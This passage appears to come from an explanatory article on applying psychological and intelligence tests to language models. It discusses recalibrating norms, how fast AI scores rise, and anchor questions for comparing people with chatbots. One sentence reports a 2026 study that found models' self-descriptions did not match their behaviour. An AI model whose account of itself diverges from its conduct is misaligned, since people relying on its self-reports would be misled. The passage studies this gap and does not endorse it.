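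Testers could also keep the questions and recalibrate the test, estimating new loadings, intercepts and norms from language models' answers. They would have to decide which language models belong in the sample, since many are versions of the same few base models. The norms would also go out of date quickly. American scores rose by about 3 points per decade, a rise known as the Flynn effect, whereas the best AI score on TrackingAI's private puzzles rose by about 3 points per month.

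New questions do not guarantee a better result either. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that statements adapted for language models suited them better than the originals, but the tests still hardly distinguished one model from another. The 2026 study of 25 language models used a questionnaire written for them and still found a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

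Recalibration also makes it impossible to compare machines with people unless some questions work the same way for both. Psychologists who translate a test use such questions as anchors. They estimate each group's ability from the anchors and let the loadings and intercepts of the other questions differ between groups. The chemistry questions that Zeinfeld and colleagues did not flag could serve as anchors for people and chatbots. Testers would first need evidence that students and chatbots use the same ability to answer them, because different abilities could produce equal success rates.
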